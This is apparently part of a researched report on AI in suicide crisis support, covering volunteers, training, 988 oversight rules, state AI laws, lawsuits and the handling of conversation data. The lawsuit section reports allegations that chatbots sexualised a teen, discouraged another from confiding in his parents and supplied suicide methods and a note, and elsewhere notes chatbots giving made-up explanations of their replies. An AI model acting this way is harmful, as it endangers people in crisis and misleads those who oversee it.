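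These findings come mainly from peer supporters who work in mental health services, so they are only a rough guide to volunteers on crisis lines. Volunteers don't expect to be paid, so low pay isn't an issue for them, but their stress could be worse. A volunteer may spend an hour with a suicidal caller and never learn whether that person survived. Some do this work with little preparation, as happened at NEDA, where people in crisis contacted a helpline whose volunteers had not been trained to help them.

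Volunteering can also be a way into clinical work, since it lets people find out whether they can do the job before paying for a degree. But many volunteers may have already planned a clinical career and signed up for the experience, so they might have become clinicians anyway. To measure how volunteering affects career choice, researchers would need to follow people who applied at the same time, including those whom the line turned away or who had to wait for a place.

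The effect on volunteers' friends and neighbours could matter more. Most people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, and many of those who do will choose a friend over a service. Someone who has asked hundreds of strangers about suicide should find it easier to ask a friend. If a fifth of Samaritans' roughly 22,000 volunteers left each year and were replaced, about 44,000 people would leave with this experience over a decade.

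The Sax Institute review offers some indirect evidence that communities benefit from having such people. Wesley LifeForce Networks, an Australian programme that helps local people organise suicide prevention, was associated with 7% fewer suicides. The study was not randomised, and the networks did more than teach people how to respond, so the figure can't be credited to better conversations between friends.

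Communities may benefit from having volunteers among them even if callers prefer to talk to someone further away. The same review describes a study of a British crisis line in which calls lasted longer when the responder was outside the caller's region. The researchers took this as a sign that callers felt more supported, though a long call can also mean the conversation is going badly.

Replacing volunteers with AI would spare them distress, but they would also lose the confidence and practice that the work provides. The effect would be greatest at services like Samaritans and smaller in the 988 network, where most centres that answered the 2025 survey had only paid staff. Using AI for only the calmer conversations could make the remaining work harder, because responders would spend more of each shift with people in danger and new volunteers would have fewer easy calls to learn from.

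### Practising with simulated callers

AI could also help prepare volunteers. In a practice conversation, a language model plays a person in crisis and the trainee responds, so beginners can make mistakes without hurting anyone. This could be especially useful at centres where responders start work without having heard a real crisis call. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) reports that Crisis Text Line uses AI in training. The paper gives no results for practice conversations there or elsewhere.

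Trainees would probably feel more confident after practising with a simulated caller, but that wouldn't show they had become better responders. A stronger test would follow the design of the ASIST trial but replace the course with practice conversations. Raters would need to score changes in real callers, because trainees might learn what works on a simulated caller that calms down more easily than a real one.

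Some volunteers already use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Neville interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who asked ChatGPT how to respond to particular problems, although the service gives them expert-checked material. One would take a point or two from ChatGPT's answer, add an idea of their own and send the result to the texter. The texter might reasonably assume that the advice came from the volunteer's training or experience.

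## Who answers for a crisis conversation

If a Crisis Text Line volunteer passes on bad advice from ChatGPT, the texter can complain to the service, which can read the transcript and retrain or dismiss the volunteer. Someone who gets the same advice directly from ChatGPT can complain to OpenAI, but no person there chose the words. OpenAI still answers to courts and regulators for its product, and it may have a fuller record of the conversation than a phone line would.

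### Checks on human responders

In the 988 network, checks begin before a responder takes a contact. SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024), the federal quality plan for the line, requires core courses, at least eight live role-plays with a trainer or supervisor, two simulated conversations, and 10 to 20 hours of observing an experienced colleague. In 2023, some responders started work without having heard a real crisis call, which should no longer happen if centres comply. Each centre also needs liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident and accreditation from an outside body, such as the American Association of Suicidology. 988 Lifeline lets an unaccredited centre join if its area needs one, but the centre must obtain accreditation within a year.

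A supervisor must be reachable during every shift. Afterwards, Vibrant, which administers the network, can ask centres for recordings and transcripts. If a responder scores below the expected standard for two quarters in a row, or a caller complains, Vibrant works with the centre on the problem and may take the responder off conversations until they improve. It can also suspend or remove a centre. Centres must review their records after a "sentinel event", a serious incident, such as a suicide, that follows a contact. They must also obey local duty-to-warn laws, which can require them to alert someone a caller has threatened.

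Vibrant in turn answers to SAMHSA, which awarded it $255 million in May to administer the line (SAMHSA, 2026). That funding gives Vibrant a strong reason to keep the agency satisfied.

These rules don't guarantee good oversight. Officials from five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed had difficulty coordinating with Vibrant, and one state sometimes had to follow up for months before Vibrant responded. SAMHSA measures the line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the waiting time. A centre could improve its answer rate and waiting times by hurrying callers off the phone, although the plan forbids time limits unless there is a clinical reason.

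Individual responders can also escape scrutiny. An unlicensed volunteer who mistreats a caller can be removed from the role but, unlike a psychologist, has no licence to lose. Callers may not know how to complain if they gave no name and never learnt the responder's, and callers who die cannot complain, so complaints probably miss many of the worst calls. Four responders told callers to go ahead and kill themselves, and researchers know this only because raters were listening to the calls.

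### Explanation, punishment and obligation

People use "accountability" to mean at least three things: being able to explain a decision, facing punishment for a bad one, and feeling bound by another person's trust.

A responder who decided against calling an ambulance can tell a supervisor why, though they may misremember or make excuses. A company can supply the exact words of a chatbot conversation and explain its design choices, such as when a filter should block a reply, but it has much more difficulty explaining why the model wrote a particular sentence. If asked, the chatbot will give a plausible reason, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the reply. Organisations that share responsibility can disagree even about the design, as NEDA and its vendor did over whether NEDA knew that Tessa could generate replies.

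Punishing a company is easier. It can pay damages or fines, usually has far more money than a volunteer, and can be ordered by a court to change its product. Nobody can punish the chatbot, but that matters little if penalties lead the company to improve it. However, penalties may come years after the harm, and the company can go bankrupt first. The 988 rules reduce the second risk by requiring centres to carry insurance.

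The sense of obligation is the hardest to replace. A volunteer may stay past their shift because they can't bear to hang up on someone who trusted them. A company's staff can feel responsible for users in general, and those who review an alert to a user's trusted contact may feel responsible for that user. But in most chatbot conversations, no other human knows what the user is confiding, so nobody can feel bound by it at the time. There is no good evidence that current chatbots feel bound by it either.

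It is unclear how much this sense of obligation affects callers' safety. Responders in the monitoring studies presumably felt some obligation and still left out basic questions. Obligation is probably most useful when nobody is checking, as in most crisis calls.

### What the law requires

The clearest rule that a human must answer a crisis line is in SAMHSA's plan, under which centres "must use trained, live crisis counselors to answer 988 contacts". A 988 centre that replaced its responders with a chatbot would break this rule and could lose its place in the network. Congress ordered SAMHSA to write the plan, but SAMHSA can revise the requirements, and they don't bind the hundreds of American crisis centres outside the network. At least one state, Mississippi, has reinforced the plan by telling its 988 centres to adopt the plan's best practices (Mississippi Department of Mental Health,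 *Provider Bulletin PR0169*, 2025).

The 988 network's 2025 standards also forbid centres from managing demand by triaging people according to risk. This seems to rule out using AI to move the most urgent texts to the front of a queue, as Crisis Text Line does.

Several states restrict AI therapy, but these laws are less suited to crisis lines. Illinois and Nevada both let licensed professionals use AI for administrative work, so Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) overstates the restrictions when it describes the two states as having completely banned AI in behavioural health. The Illinois act, passed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act exempts peer support, which it defines as help from individuals with lived experience, so a chatbot that made up such experience would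 be unlikely to qualify.

Colorado followed in 2026 with a law that allows only licensed humans to deliver psychotherapy. According to its sponsors, the Colorado House Democrats, professionals may use AI only for administrative tasks, must oversee it, and must tell patients when they use it to record or transcribe a session. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly also makes breaking these rules misconduct for mental health professionals. Digital Health Insights reports that Tennessee forbids advertising an AI system as able to act as a qualified mental health professional.

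A service could stay outside some of these laws by calling what it offers "support" instead of "therapy". NEDA's volunteers did not provide therapy, so a chatbot that replaced them might not count as AI therapy, depending on how regulators and courts read each law's definitions.

Other laws require companies to act when a user seems suicidal. In California, the operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol to keep it from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the details on its website, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it is AI. New York similarly requires operators to detect possible self-harm and refer users to help.

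Nearly a dozen states now have such laws, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. State attorneys general usually enforce them, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let private individuals sue. Rhode Island enacted one in June, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). Operators there will have to tell the attorney general each year how often their safety protocols were triggered. These reports will show how many referrals chatbots make but not whether anyone called the number, and in the small study by Ajmani and colleagues, nobody called.

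Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts without defining them. Hanson objects that no widely validated method predicts suicide outside clinical settings, and describes a test in which a chatbot treated a user's remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question. The objection is sound for predicting suicide but weaker for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in what a user has written, which the best current models do fairly reliably. A regulator could reasonably require chatbots to detect such signs without requiring them to predict who will attempt suicide.

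These laws don't specify when a chatbot must end a conversation, but AB 1988, a 2026 California bill, would. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a chatbot would have to show a warning and the 988 number after a user's first credible expression of crisis. After a second such expression within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

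This would bring a person into the conversation when the user may need one most. But the user would get no reply until the moderator acted, which could feel like rejection just after they had confided something. The rule could help if a moderator responded within a minute or two, but it might do harm if the review took until morning.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, though states have continued to pass them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that claims to diagnose or treat an illness, but it generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. A company can therefore face less scrutiny for marketing a chatbot as a companion than as a treatment for depression, even if suicidal people use both. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the technology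 in November 2025.

### Lawsuits over deaths

The best-known case against Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship and that the company had failed to protect him when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product.

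In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive a first challenge, but no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had died that April, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had suggested he seek help more than 100 times. If those suggestions appeared in the same conversations as the alleged encouragement, they are a weak defence of the chatbot's overall conduct, because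 a human responder who repeatedly told a caller to get help but also helped them plan their death would have failed badly.

Many more cases have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims while its products assisted or failed to discourage suicide, among other harms. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, says one of its new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old. A coordinated proceeding in California now covers many of the group's earlier cases.

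States have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky was the first to sue over chatbot harm, in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General says in the complaint that the app lacked effective age checks, parental controls and adequate filters. Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18.

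Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot company must alert anyone when a user is dangerous. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A threat to other people raises different legal questions from a threat to oneself, so a ruling in that case might not settle the suicide cases. But if OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, a chatbot company could know more about a user's state of mind than a crisis line does and have less obligation to act.

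Most of these claims are still allegations. A court would decide only whether a company's conduct contributed to one person's death, usually on the balance of probabilities. A verdict for either side would not show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to whether chatbots are more dangerous than human responders. Families can often read what a chatbot wrote, as Sophie Rottenberg's did, but they may never learn that a relative who died had phoned a crisis line.

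### Who controls the conversation afterwards

A record that helps a family discover what happened can also be sold, stolen or used for something the caller never agreed to. The 988 rules reduce this risk by restricting what centres collect and share. Callers don't have to give a name, and centres need consent to share identifying details outside the network, even with funders. The rules make exceptions for emergencies, when a centre can use the caller's phone number to try to find them. Centres must keep a record of each contact for at least three years.

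Human services have misused people's trust too. Crisis Text Line gave anonymised conversation data to Loris.ai, a company it had created to make customer service software, and expected to share in the profits. It did not sell the data, and it hoped the income would support its free service. But people who had texted in despair had little reason to expect that their words would help a business handle complaints. Reporters revealed the arrangement in 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it soon after the public outcry. More recently, one of its volunteers told Neville about pasting parts of real conversations into ChatGPT for suggested replies, which gave them to a company the texter had not contacted.

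Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). After it filed for bankruptcy in October, the company put those records up for sale with the rest of the business. They included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

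The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Maryland's attorney general said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". According to Constantin, the attorneys general also said the company had promised never to sell users' data. They asked the bankruptcy court to change the terms of the auction, which was set for 1 December. A court can limit such a sale, but people who confided in a character can't choose who buys their data.

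Crisis Text Line depends on public trust, so it had good reason to back down quickly. A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and its users' conversations may be among its few valuable assets. A crisis line that ran out of money could face similar pressure. One difference is that a phone line may have only brief notes about an anonymous caller to sell, while a companion app can have months of intimate conversation linked to an account.

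Safety laws can make this problem worse. To detect suicidal thoughts, a company has to analyse what users write and may need to keep it. Hanson points out that Washington's health privacy law restricts the use of conclusions an AI draws about someone's mental state, while other laws require companies to look for suicide risk. Companies could reduce the conflict by deleting most conversations soon after they end, but then auditors and bereaved families would have less to examine.

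### Checking every conversation

Chatbots have one clear advantage in oversight because a company can log every conversation, search the logs for a particular mistake and correct it for all users at once. Human services usually check only a sample of conversations. Stamatis and Hull's audit of a single chatbot covered more than seven times as many conversations as Mishara's team heard in about ten months. A company could also rerun old conversations through a new version before releasing it. A crisis centre has no equivalent way to test how a tired volunteer would handle past calls.

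This is a gain for safety, especially in detecting rare failures that a small sample would miss. But a log helps only if someone reads it and acts on what they find. Tessa's operator had transcripts too, yet outsiders discovered the chatbot's dieting advice. The company also usually decides who may see the logs, what counts as a mistake and whether to publish the results, so even a thorough audit may not be independent. In the 988 network, Vibrant can review a centre's conversations and remove the centre. An equivalent for chatbots would need an outside body with access to conversations and the power to suspend the product.

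Services staffed by people can have some of this advantage too. Text lines already have transcripts, and phone lines can record calls, so AI could check far more of their responders' conversations than supervisors have time to review. This would raise the same privacy questions, though.

### What suicide-prevention bodies want

The main organisations accept some uses of AI but want stronger safeguards. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) has set up a taskforce on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* says that chatbots may widen access to support, but it also raises questions about safety, accountability and fairness, especially in poorer countries, where regulation and local evidence can be limited. Human crisis lines may also be hardest to reach in those countries, so both the possible benefit and the risk of chatbots could be greatest there.

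Samaritans advises technology companies on how to support suicidal users and wants the British government and the regulator Ofcom to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), the Oregon crisis service Lines for Life welcomed a law that requires companion apps to detect suicidal thoughts and connect users to services such as 988. Both groups run helplines, so they have an interest in keeping humans at the centre of crisis support, but they also have long experience of the work.

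Crisis services disagree more about whether to use AI themselves. Trans Lifeline says it uses no machine learning in its support, while Crisis Text Line uses AI for triage and training but has humans handle every conversation. A service that discloses its use of AI can lose some callers. In an Australian survey that Neville cites, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use the crisis service Lifeline if they knew it relied on automation. The survey predates ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since. But a service that hid its use of AI would deny callers the chance to refuse it, and could lose more of them if they found out.
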